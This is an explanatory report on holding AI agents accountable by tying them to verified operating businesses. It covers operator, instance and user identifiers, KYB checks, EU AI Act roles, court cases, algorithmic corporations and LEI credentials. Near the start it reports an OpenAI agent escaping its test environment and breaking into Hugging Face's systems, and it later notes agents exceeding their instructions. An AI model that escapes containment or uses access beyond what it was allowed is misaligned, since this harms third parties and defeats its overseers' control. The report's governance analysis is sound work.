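# Verified Businesses as the Accountable Party Behind AI Agents

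## AI agents, the businesses that run them and the people who use them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, booking or sending messages, with little human direction. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, and it tries to complete the task using websites, payment systems and messaging services. Such agents are already consumer products. Meta's Muse, for example, orders groceries and books travel, and The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026) describes it as highly popular. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from humans and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite those figures in arguing for new ways to hold agents to account.

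When an agent causes harm, someone has to be able to stop it, explain what it did and take responsibility for the damage. The agent cannot be held legally responsible, and the people it harmed may not know who runs it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its own evaluation. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the companies linked the two events only when their investigations converged. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to step in.

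One proposal is to tie every agent, by default, to the business that runs it. A know-your-business (KYB) check first establishes that the company legally exists, who controls it and who may act for it. The agent then carries proof of the company's name wherever it operates, while the company's individual customers stay unnamed.

### The parties

A hypothetical travel firm sells its 40,000 customers an agent that searches for hotels, compares prices, books a room and pays. The firm pays another company for access to the language model the agent uses, and it runs the agent's software on rented servers. Five parties are involved in each booking, and each sees a different part of it.

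| Party | Who that is | In the example | What it sees of a booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The organization that trains the underlying model | The company that sells the firm access to its model | Text going into and out of the model, under the travel firm's account |
| Operator | The organization that puts the agent into service and runs it, for itself or for its users | The travel firm | The customer's account and instructions, and the agent's inputs and outputs |
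| User | The person who gives the agent its task | A customer who wants two nights in Lisbon | Their own instructions and whatever the agent reports back |
| Service | The website, bank or other party on which the agent acts | The hotel's booking site, the card company | The requests that reach it |
| Provider of computing power | The company that supplies the machines | The cloud company | How much computing the firm rents, and when |

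These roles largely follow *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which calls the operator the "deployer". Its "developer" also includes anyone who builds the software around the model, so the travel firm would be a developer too. One company can fill several roles. OpenAI trains models and also runs agents for the public, and a bank that runs an agent for its own staff is both the operator and the users' employer. A person who runs a self-hosted agent on a home computer has no operator, so a scheme that starts from the operator needs to handle this case separately.

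The operator matters so much because it can usually see everything that goes into an agent and everything that comes out. Chan's summary of *Visibility into AI Agents* describes deployers as useful intermediaries for this reason, though privacy concerns sometimes keep them from using that access. Chocron and colleagues describe how the other parties see less. The service observes the harmful action but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model has the account but cannot see what the agent did in the world. They propose searching the model company's logs for the responsible account. In the travel example, that account belongs to the travel firm, so the search would identify the firm and not the traveller. An investigator starting from either the hotel or the model company would therefore probably need the travel firm's records to identify the individual customer.

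### Instance, operator, user

Identifying an agent can mean naming the running copy, the business that runs it or the person who gave it the task, and each name is useful for different things.

An instance is one running copy of an agent, roughly one user's session. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a process in an operating system, in that each instance has its own interaction history, memory and set of tools. If 3,000 of the firm's customers look for hotels on a Friday evening, at least 3,000 instances are running, and they need not behave alike. One may have read a web page with hidden malicious instructions and begun to flood hotels with messages while the others work normally. With an identifier for that instance, a booking site can block it alone, and several sites can discover that they are complaining about the same instance, but they cannot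 tell from the identifier whom to contact.

A hotel that knows which travel firm operates an agent can report a fault to the firm, ask the firm to shut down the faulty copy and keep its logs, or take the firm to court. But without an instance identifier, a booking site can't tell one copy of the firm's agent from another, so to stop one copy's messages immediately, it has to turn away 40,000 customers.

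The user's name matters most when the user's instruction is at fault. If a customer tells the agent to book rooms with stolen card details, the police need to know who the customer is, and a booking site that knows can refuse them again when they return through a competitor's agent. The user's name is also the most revealing of the three. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines a traveller who asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and allows for a job interview the current employer should not hear about. No single party to the purchase needs to know all of that.

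None of these is the name of the software. Hundreds of companies may build agents on the same model, so knowing which model made a request is not enough to determine who is responsible. Flanagan points out that knowing the model also gives a service very little help in deciding whether to grant the request.

The names can be used together without all being public. A hotel might see the travel firm's name and an instance number, while the firm keeps the list that matches numbers to customers. This is operator-level attribution, which links an action to the operator but not to the user. Chan and colleagues, in the infrastructure paper, stress that binding an agent to a legal identity need not make that identity visible. They compare the arrangement to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the driver. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares it to a credit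 card, where the merchant checks that the card is valid but only the bank knows which cardholder it belongs to, unless legal process compels the bank to disclose this.

### The proposal as three claims

The case for a verified business as the default rests on three claims:

1. Naming the operator is enough to trace most incidents.
2. Naming the operator serves most of the goals of oversight.
3. Naming the operator leaves the users unnamed.

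All three presuppose that the name is worth something. Birch (2026), in *The Know-Your-Business Business*, argues that this is where most discussion of agent identity goes wrong, because it looks at the agent and neglects the company. For an agent that claims to come from a large bank, he sets out a chain: the bank exists as a legal entity, a properly appointed person has authority to act for it, and that person has authorized this agent to do this task within these limits. If the company at the start of the chain is a shell with a folder of PDFs, a fraudster's agent ends up with credentials as polished as those of a real corporate treasurer. (A credential is a digitally signed statement, such as "this key belongs to company X", that others can check.)

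Birch has trade between businesses in mind, where the company that sends the agent also wants the goods. The travel firm, however, runs the agent for a customer who wants a room in Lisbon, and checking the firm doesn't show whether the customer asked for that room. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, therefore makes the operator's signature only the first of three checks. The service then checks whether the person's permission covers the exact action, and finally applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation.

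A trace is the series of steps that leads from a harmful action to the party responsible for it. Whether the operator's name is enough to trace most incidents depends on how common each kind of incident is, which reasoning about single cases cannot settle. If a bug in the travel firm's software books every customer two rooms, the trace ends at the firm, which caused the fault and can repair it. In the case of the stolen cards, the trace must continue past the firm, and its success depends on what the firm recorded about its customers and will hand over. Some agents will have no verified business behind them.

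*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Identifiers should let others verify whom they are dealing with and later attribute actions to an agent or deployment, and should support intervention when a system malfunctions. Knowing the operator's name helps considerably with all three. The principle also calls for establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. When an agent acts for a customer, the operator's name doesn't establish the last two.

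Users stay unnamed only in the sense that the scheme itself does not name them. A hotel will normally want a guest's name on the booking, whether a person or an agent makes it. Operator-level attribution can protect the customer's other activity, such as searches, price comparisons and the hotels they looked at and rejected. Even then, services may be able to identify the customer from other data, a risk that belongs with the wider question of what users disclose.

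Hadfield and colleagues report on a rival design, sketched at a workshop of 25 participants in August 2026. A third party would run a registry that links each agent to its "principal", the ultimate legal person on whose behalf it acts. Other parties would see only a pseudonym, which they could ask the registry to trace. The company that provides the agent would have a separate entry. For the travel agent, the principal would arguably be the customer, so the registry would hold the identities of 40,000 people, which the travel firm would otherwise keep to itself. Both designs hide the customer's identity from the hotel, but they differ on who holds it and whether anyone besides the operator needs it.

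There is not yet enough experience to decide between them. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity frameworks for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

### Two papers from 2024

The proposal draws on two 2024 papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Visibility into AI Agents* argues that societies lack information they need about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and it calls this information visibility. An agent can take several consequential steps before a person notices, and it can create other agents to do parts of its task. Some harms also emerge only in the aggregate. For example, bias in hiring agents may become apparent only when someone looks across many companies.

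The paper assesses three measures. Agent identifiers show that an agent is involved in an interaction, and may also identify the particular agent and link to an "agent card" with details such as its goals, its permissions, its user and the companies behind it. Real-time monitoring checks behaviour as it happens and flags or blocks breaches of clear rules, such as a payment above a set limit, without requiring anyone to store the data. Activity logs are stored records that investigators can search after an incident, and they may reveal harms that no monitor could have recognized at the time. Each measure has lighter and more intrusive versions, and the paper's general rule is that intrusiveness should increase with risk.

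All of this depends on the operator. The paper predicted that operators would account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were then available only through them. That reasoning still holds for the most capable models, but models that anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to the *Singapore Consensus*.

Chan and colleagues consider enlisting cloud companies and services to enforce the measures for agents that run without an operator, but they worry about the effects on privacy and the concentration of power. To limit the damage, they suggest, among other things, that visibility into business uses of agents may be more important than visibility into personal uses, and that regulation could place duties on businesses above a certain size that use agents. They mention this briefly as a possibility and do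 not support it with data. It also does not clearly cover the travel firm, which runs an agent that a customer uses to plan a holiday. If "business use" means that an agent does a company's own work, such as its accounts, then the Lisbon booking is a personal use, where they suggest visibility may be less important.

Later the same year, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worked out the identifier in detail in *IDs for AI Systems*. They modelled it on the aircraft tail number, which belongs to one plane and leads to its maintenance and incident history. Each ID would belong to one instance of an AI system and consist of a unique identifier and attributes, meaning any information that might help others decide how to deal with that instance. The operator's name is one possible attribute, but it is not among the three they tentatively recommend for a basic version: a document describing the system,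 a database of its past incidents, and links to the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

Their scenarios nevertheless depend on reaching the operator. In one, a user's recommendation agent malfunctions and begins to spam discussion forums. The forums find the operator's name in the agent's ID and notify it. After receiving several reports about the same ID, the operator investigates. It can then use the instance identifier to shut down the right copy, and tell the user. Nobody outside the company needs to learn who the user is. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would attach a user identifier only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company uses AI to interface with critical infrastructure, and they suggest that verified user identities might be available only to government authorities.

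Neither paper proposes KYB as a general default. Both mention know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks already run, only in passing, chiefly for high-risk activities or as something governments might have reason to consult. *Visibility into AI Agents* explicitly does not advocate immediate implementation and calls for further study. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experimentation in settings such as large payments and contact with real people. It doubts that universal ID requirements are warranted, and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate. Requiring a verified business behind every agent, even one that compares hotel prices, goes well beyond this, and defenders of that requirement need their own justification for extending it from high-stakes uses to ordinary errands.

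They also have to settle how to treat chains of companies, which *IDs for AI Systems* does not examine in depth and leaves to future work. Its definitions allow for one company to run a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a customer. The travel firm is already part of such a chain, and if a software supplier had assembled the agent for it, hotels asking whose agent it was would have at least three companies to choose from.

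## Which company in the chain is the one to name

A hotel that asks whose agent made a booking wants someone to stop a faulty copy, explain what happened or pay for the damage. A company in the chain may be able to do only one of these things, so it helps to put the same three tests to each candidate:

- Does the company see what goes into the agent and what comes out? Without that access it cannot explain an incident.
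- Can it stop the agent, and can it stop a single copy or only all of them at once?
- Did it choose the agent's purpose, and does it gain from the work? A company that did could have decided not to run the agent, which makes it the fairest one to charge for the damage.

*Agent Accountability in the Real World* (Li, 2026), a commentary for the security company Orange Cyberdefense, lists what a business controls when it deploys an agent: the agent's objective; the information, tools, credentials and networks it can reach; how long it runs; which actions need approval; which records are kept; and when it must stop. Li was writing about the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a case in which one company controlled every item. In a longer chain, several companies each control some of them.

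### Four agents and the companies behind them

The simplest case is a consumer assistant that its developer runs, such as an OpenAI agent ordering groceries. OpenAI sees the conversation and the agent's actions, can end the session, and chose to offer the product and charge for it. The user picks the errand, which matters if the errand is a crime, but OpenAI is the only company the supermarket can turn to. The only remaining choice is which legal entity to name, since a corporate group may contain several and a claimant needs one that a court can hold liable.

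The tests identify the travel firm from the previous section as the company to name, even though it has suppliers. The firm chose the service and profits from it, sees more of each booking than either supplier, and is the only one that can shut down a single copy. The model developer can close the firm's account, but that would stop every copy the firm runs, and the developer did not decide that its model should book hotels. The cloud company can only switch off the servers. The model developer's name is still worth keeping as a fallback. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues concede that an operator may not respond when a service reports a malfunction, and a hotel in that position needs another company to call.

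Deciding which company to name is harder when a business rents its agent from a vendor. Suppose 2,000 dental practices rent an agent that phones patients to fill cancelled appointments. An agent platform built the agent on another company's model and runs it on its own systems.

| Candidate | Sees inputs and outputs | Can stop the agent | Chose the purpose and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text passing through the model, under the platform's account | Only by cutting off the platform and all 2,000 practices | Earns a usage fee, whatever the calls are for |
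| Agent platform | Every call for every practice | Yes, down to a single call | Designed the product and earns a subscription |
| Dental practice | Its own calendar and the reports the platform supplies | Its own agent, through the platform's settings | Decided to have its patients phoned and earns from the filled appointments |

An agent that calls patients should carry a credential that names the practice as the responsible business and the platform as the company to contact in an emergency. If the credential names only the platform, a telephone company can have a malfunctioning agent stopped quickly, but a patient who gets a call at midnight sees the name of a software company they have never dealt with and doesn't learn which practice ordered the calls. If it names only the practice, the patient knows where to complain, but the receptionist who takes the complaint can't read the logs.

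Naming only the platform would take less work, because one check would cover 2,000 customers, but it would also let any business that can pay for a subscription benefit from the platform's good reputation. The proposal promises anonymity to individual users, and a company that rents an agent for its own business has a much weaker claim to it. The case is harder for a self-employed dentist, because naming the business also identifies the person.

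Chan and colleagues have a rule for part of this case, in an appendix on customers who resell access. If one company offers a system to a business customer, which builds a second system on top and serves it to a user, the business customer should link its own system's ID to the first company's ID or copy the information across. They wrote the rule so that the end user could see the underlying system, but a hotel or telephone company could follow the same link. The rule's weakness is that it relies on the business customer to pass the information on, so the first company would have to work with its customer to ensure this.

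Sometimes no single company runs the whole task. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030 about a person who lets an AI assistant fix a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to look at nearby networks. It also works with the home's smart speaker and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. According to the records, an agent calling itself a particular build of the assistant approved the connection, but no company acknowledges it, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

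The tests give only a partial answer for each party. Each company saw what its own agents did and could stop only those agents. The householder wanted faster internet, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody chose to enter the contractor's network. A workable default is to start with the operator of the assistant that accepted the task, because that assistant engaged the other agents and could have stopped relying on them. Each of the other agents would carry its own operator's name and a link to the agent that engaged it, which Chan and colleagues call its ancestor.

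Those links can break. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can combine agents from two operators in their own system, and neither operator would detect the combination. In that case, no business accepted the task as a whole. The links also don't show how to divide the blame. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that current agent protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. They consider it an open question whether the business behind an agent that directs a swarm of others should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

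### What the law already says

The European Union's AI Act defines two roles that could determine which company to name. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes providers as developers and deployers as users, a handy shorthand that is misleading for agents. If a software supplier builds a booking agent and a travel firm offers it under its own brand, the travel firm is a provider even though it did not develop the agent. It is probably also a deployer, because it runs the agent under its authority. A customer who uses the agent to plan a holiday is neither, because that use is personal.

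In the dental example, the platform would be the provider and the practice the deployer. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a business, including a deployer, takes on the provider's duties for high-risk uses if it puts its own label on another company's system, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk purpose. The Act's roles therefore depend largely on branding, authority and purpose, which resembles the purpose test. A platform that can stop the agent may not be the brand customers see or the business that chose the task.

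As of December 2026, many of the duties attached to these roles have not started. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act's general provisions, including the definitions, have applied since February 2025, and most of its other rules since 2 August 2026. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both sets of rules to these dates, partly because the technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

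A booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the travel firm's main duty under the Act is probably transparency. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be informed they are dealing with an AI system. As Chan and colleagues note, they may still not know which system it is, and the rule doesn't require anyone to tell them which business runs it.

The recitals of the Omnibus, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, show how legislators divide responsibility when both provider and deployer could be at fault. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system meant to produce such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce them. Providers that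 keep effective control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also have to follow up on reported methods of misuse. Legislators thus asked more of the company that can still intervene.

Courts and tribunals have identified the front-line business as the accountable party by simpler reasoning. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36, applied within the 90 days and received no refund.

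Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the submission remarkable. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and had caused the customer a loss when he reasonably relied on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

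Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal decided the case without knowing who had built it. That supports naming the business that deals with the customer. But the ruling binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave information, without buying or sending anything. Moffatt also knew from the start which company to pursue, so the case shows who is responsible once the business is known, but not how to identify it.

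A vendor may still be responsible when its customer is too. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not find the vendor liable. If such claims succeed, there will be a further reason for a rented agent's credential to list both companies.

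Businesses may also argue that they could not have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do. Blycha and colleagues reply that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and that published incidents have already put businesses on notice that agents exceed their instructions. California is testing a related question against a developer, OpenAI, which it sued in November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

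### A company that AIs run

In *How to Count AIs*, law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose creating a new company instead of naming one already in the chain. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. Whoever formed one would have to disclose its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only after it was publicly recorded, as with land. By contrast, many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it.

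A new A-corp would give one AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. Whoever held the key could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could also issue tokens, which are signed permissions limited by time, amount or kind of action, and revoke them later. In the story of the slow internet connection, the assistant might give one copy a token to inspect network settings without changing them, and another a token to spend up to $100. The other company's model would get read-only access. A shop or bank would check the signature and whether the requested action falls within the token's limits, without needing to know how many AIs were involved. If something went wrong, investigators would trace the delegations from the token to the private key, the A-corp and its human owner.

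An A-corp handles a mixed swarm better than a set of company names does, because any AI that acts with the A-corp's credentials commits the A-corp. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not argue this about a subordinate AI, because the law would recognize no separate agent to blame. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also want the A-corp to make AIs themselves respond to legal penalties, which depends on whether agents need stable identities of their own.

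A public registry would record each A-corp's existence, its owners and its public keys, which let anyone check its signatures. It could also publish each agent's limits, such as deals of up to $10,000 in one market until a set date. A transaction beyond those limits would fail, as a card payment does when it exceeds the cardholder's limit. *How to Count AIs* estimates that a check would take roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds and compares the system to the certificates browsers use to verify websites. As a legal precedent, it cites Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognize organizations that govern themselves through an algorithm.

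The proposal would eventually make all this compulsory. AIs that take economically significant actions would have to register and present credentials, and businesses dealing with them would have to check those credentials. A business that failed to check could become jointly liable for any harm the AI caused. The proposal's case against relying on voluntary adoption is that some parties prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, some agents will lie, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

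### Whether the A-corp would clarify responsibility or shield the owner

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than their stake in the A-corp. They argue that existing law already makes exceptions. A court can "pierce the veil" and hold owners personally liable if they gave the entity too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Owners who order wrongdoing or negligently create a harmful AI would also remain liable. If an owner could not practicably have prevented the harm, they argue, making the owner pay deters nothing. They also expect limited liability to encourage people to register, just as it encourages people to start businesses. They would accept wider veil piercing or even unlimited liability if experience supported the change.

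If Air Canada's chatbot had been an A-corp with $300 in its account, the airline's rejected argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity would have been correct. Moffatt might still have won, because the tribunal based the duty of care on the relationship between an airline and its customer, which would still have existed. But the airline could have blamed the A-corp for the wrong answer. To recover $812.02 from the airline, Moffatt, who had no lawyer, would then have had to show that the airline was itself at fault or persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil. For small losses, this extra step could deter people from bringing a claim.

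The deterrence argument is also weaker than it looks, because an owner who has to pay for accidents that no precaution could prevent still has a reason to run fewer risky agents, keep them away from risky tasks or buy insurance. The travel firm chose to offer automated bookings to 40,000 people and earns money from them. If it can put each booking agent in an A-corp with little money, it keeps the profits while customers and hotels bear any losses the A-corp can't cover. The firm is probably a limited liability company already, so the A-corp would add a second liability shield.

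Much therefore depends on how much money an A-corp must hold. *How to Count AIs* expects the amounts to vary and parties to large transactions to avoid A-corps that could not cover the damage. A bank can avoid them but the injured pedestrian can't, which is the reason the proposal gives for not relying on markets to make A-corps register. Without minimum capital or compulsory insurance, the pedestrian would know from the registration exactly whom to sue but might have nothing to collect.

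The proposal could clarify responsibility without creating a new legal person. The travel firm could register its own public keys and give each booking agent a token with a spending limit. Blycha and colleagues propose something closer to this, a registry that treats AI systems as legal objects and ties each one to one or more identified legal persons. A claimant could then trace an agent to a business without a new entity between them. Blycha and colleagues do share one concern with the defenders of limited liability, warning that strict liability could become an obstacle to using agents if businesses lack infrastructure to help them manage and insure the risk.

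The A-corp looks more useful where no company exists to name. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has little reason to register it, but limited liability would give them one by protecting their savings. The authorities would then get information they otherwise lack. They would learn much less if the registrant were a firm that already has a legal name, a registered owner and a bank account.

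Disclosing owners is also hard to reconcile with keeping users unnamed. If every customer's booking agent had its own A-corp, owned by the customer, the registry would list every customer. The credential could still hide the customer's name from the hotel, but *How to Count AIs* also calls for ownership to be disclosed and changes to be publicly recorded. Customers could then stay unnamed only if the registry withheld owners' names from ordinary searches.

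Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. One worry is that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulates them least. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that governments can require registration for access to American markets and computing power. They add that AIs with bad goals would seek resources anyway, and that courts can more easily confiscate what an A-corp openly holds. Both replies assume that the registered owner is the real one. They also observe that people hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. If an A-corp's disclosed owner were a stand-in, its valid signature would lead investigators to the wrong person.

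## How a business is verified and what the checks miss

The operator's name is only as reliable as the know-your-business check behind it, as Birch's example of a shell company with polished credentials illustrates. Banks have long run such checks before opening company accounts, and researchers have tested how well banks and other checkers carry them out.

### The check, step by step

Suppose the travel firm applies for a credential that its booking agent can show to hotels. The verifier, perhaps a bank or a company that issues certificates, starts with the company register in the firm's home country. The entry lists the firm's legal name, registration number, directors, date of formation and whether it is still active. This check catches an invented company but not a shell company, which legally exists but has no staff and sells nothing. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman,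 reports that people in dozens of countries can set one up online within days or even hours, sometimes for a few hundred dollars. Most shell companies serve lawful purposes, such as owning other companies, so the verifier can't refuse them all.

Next the verifier confirms the address, using a lease, a utility bill, a bank statement or a code sent by post. Honest online firms often have no office of their own, and the businesses that sell shell companies also sell virtual offices, so a confirmed address may give an investigator little more than a place to send letters. Documents are also getting easier to fake. Biometric Update's *AI-generated fraud accelerates push for cryptographic organizational identity* links the growing interest in signed company credentials to AI-generated documents and made-up organizations.

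The verifier then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the firm. The applicant normally lists everyone who holds more than a set share, often 25%, and supplies their identity documents, plus an ownership chart if they hold their shares through other companies. If the country has a register of owners, the verifier may be able to check the list against it. But most of this evidence comes from the applicant. A nominee, someone who lends their name to the person in charge, can pass these checks because they have a genuine passport and may well appear in the register.

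An impostor can copy the registration number of a real company with honest owners and apply without the company's knowledge. The verifier therefore checks that the applicant is a listed director or holds a board resolution or power of attorney, then contacts the company using details it found independently. If the register has accepted a false change of director, the verifier will confirm the impostor.

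Software then compares the names of the firm, its directors and its owners with sanctions lists published by the United Nations, the European Union, the US Treasury and other authorities. Common names and different transliterations produce false matches that a person has to clear. The lists include only people and companies that an authority has already identified, so a new front company with an unknown nominee will pass this check.

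These answers hold only for the day of the check. Companies close, change hands and come under sanctions, so a verifier should repeat the check at intervals and whenever the register shows a change. According to CyberInsider's *Inside the Underground Market for EV Code Signing Certificates*, the criminals behind the banking trojan Grandoreiro were using a certificate in May 2024 in the name of a company that had closed in June 2023. They had apparently impersonated the company to get the certificate. Checking the company's status in the register should have caught this.

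No step examines the agent. A firm with perfect papers can still run a badly built one.

### The Legal Entity Identifier and its signed form

Two companies in different countries can share a name, and one company can appear under several spellings. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that belongs to a single legal entity, removes that ambiguity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a not-for-profit organization, runs the system. Authorized issuers compare each applicant's details with the local company register and publish the result in a free database. Banking and securities regulators already use the LEI to identify institutions, according to *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), a draft specification for agent software.

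For the travel firm, the LEI helps with the register and address steps but does not name the beneficial owners. The database can show which parent company includes the firm in its accounts. A shell company can also hold a valid LEI, and because the codes are public, anyone can type another company's code into a message.

The verifiable LEI (vLEI) deals with the copying. Issuers authorized by GLEIF give a company a signed credential containing its LEI, and people in the company receive credentials linked to it. Some cover official roles, such as chief financial officer, and others cover roles that the company defines for particular dealings. Someone presented with a credential can check the signatures back to GLEIF and see whether it has been revoked. GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025) calls the vLEI the only digital tool that can extend verification to individual people, though this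 is GLEIF's own assessment of its competitors.

The vLEI helps most with checking the applicant's authority to act for the business, because it replaces a scanned board resolution with a signed statement that the recipient can verify. It does little to reveal a nominee owner, because an issuer can be deceived into signing a false statement.

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) extends the idea to agents. It holds that existing law can already allocate responsibility for what agents do, and that businesses mainly lack practical ways to prove who authorized an agent to do what. It proposes an Agent Mandate Credential. A chief financial officer with a vLEI role credential would issue one to a treasury agent, setting limits like those on an A-corp's tokens and naming the permitted counterparties. Before paying, a payment company would check the chain from the agent through the officer to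 the LEI of the officer's company.

This is a working paper and does not necessarily represent the foundation's official position. The paper acknowledges that the credential's format is still undefined and that payment companies have no standard interface for checking it. GLEIF also has an interest in a design that relies on its own identifiers.

A credential can include details fixed when it is issued, such as the officer's name and the agent's spending limit. Each payment still requires a check of whether the supplier came under sanctions that morning, how much of the limit the agent has already spent, and whether the officer has withdrawn the mandate, because these can change between two actions.

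GLEIF estimates that verifying a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the verifier already holds recent copies of the issuers' keys and revocation records, and several seconds if it has to fetch them. For 28 million consumer purchases a day, roughly the number of American ride, grocery and similar card transactions in the example, verifying with stored copies needs less than one server running all day, while fetching the records each time needs thousands. Verifiers will therefore store copies, and a company that loses its credential may go on trading until those copies expire.

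The main commercial attraction of verification credentials is that they can be reused. According to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*, GLEIF reported that a test with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, showed how reusable credentials could spare small companies repeated checks. But when banks accept another verifier's answer instead of running their own checks, they give up a chance to notice that the answer was wrong.

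### Shopping for an anonymous company

The best evidence on ownership checks comes from researchers who posed as customers to test a rule of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. The rule requires countries to ensure that authorities can get adequate, accurate and timely information on who owns and controls a company. Findley and colleagues argue that getting this information depends in practice on the businesses that form companies for clients, because police powers stop at national borders and hardly any registers recorded owners at the time.

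In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these businesses in 182 countries. The senders were 21 invented consultants who wanted a company in order to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Most of the emails asked what identity documents the seller would need. The researchers randomly varied the customer's background and the other details in the email. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Another came from a country with severe corruption and worked in government procurement, and a third worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Some emails quoted the FATF rule, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

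Two people separately coded each reply. A seller met the standard only if it asked for a notarized or certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. The researchers never bought a company.

Of the sellers' replies, 48% fell short of the standard, and 22% asked for no identity document. Many sellers never answered, so a customer in the international sample would have needed about 12 approaches, on average, to get an offer of an untraceable company. The average was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Among American sellers who replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample.

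Approaches using the corruption profile led to no-document offers 8.9% of the time, almost the same as the baseline's 8.7%. The terrorism profile lowered the rate to 5.4%. Quoting the rule changed little, which suggests that ignorance of the rule was not the cause. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, lowered the rate from 11.1% to 7.6%.

The researchers sent a harmless question to the sellers who had never replied, to test whether they had been screening out suspicious customers. More than 90% ignored that question too.

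The study measured what sellers asked for by email, so it could overstate or understate how strictly they check. A seller who requests a passport copy may never look at it, while one who requests nothing at first may want documents before completing the order. But the differences between countries are too large for this to explain. In eight countries with at least 25 approaches to sellers, among them Denmark, Jersey and the Cayman Islands, no seller offered a company without documents. Findley and colleagues attribute good results to licensing sellers, auditing them and punishing those who don't comply. Whoever verifies agent operators will probably need the same supervision.

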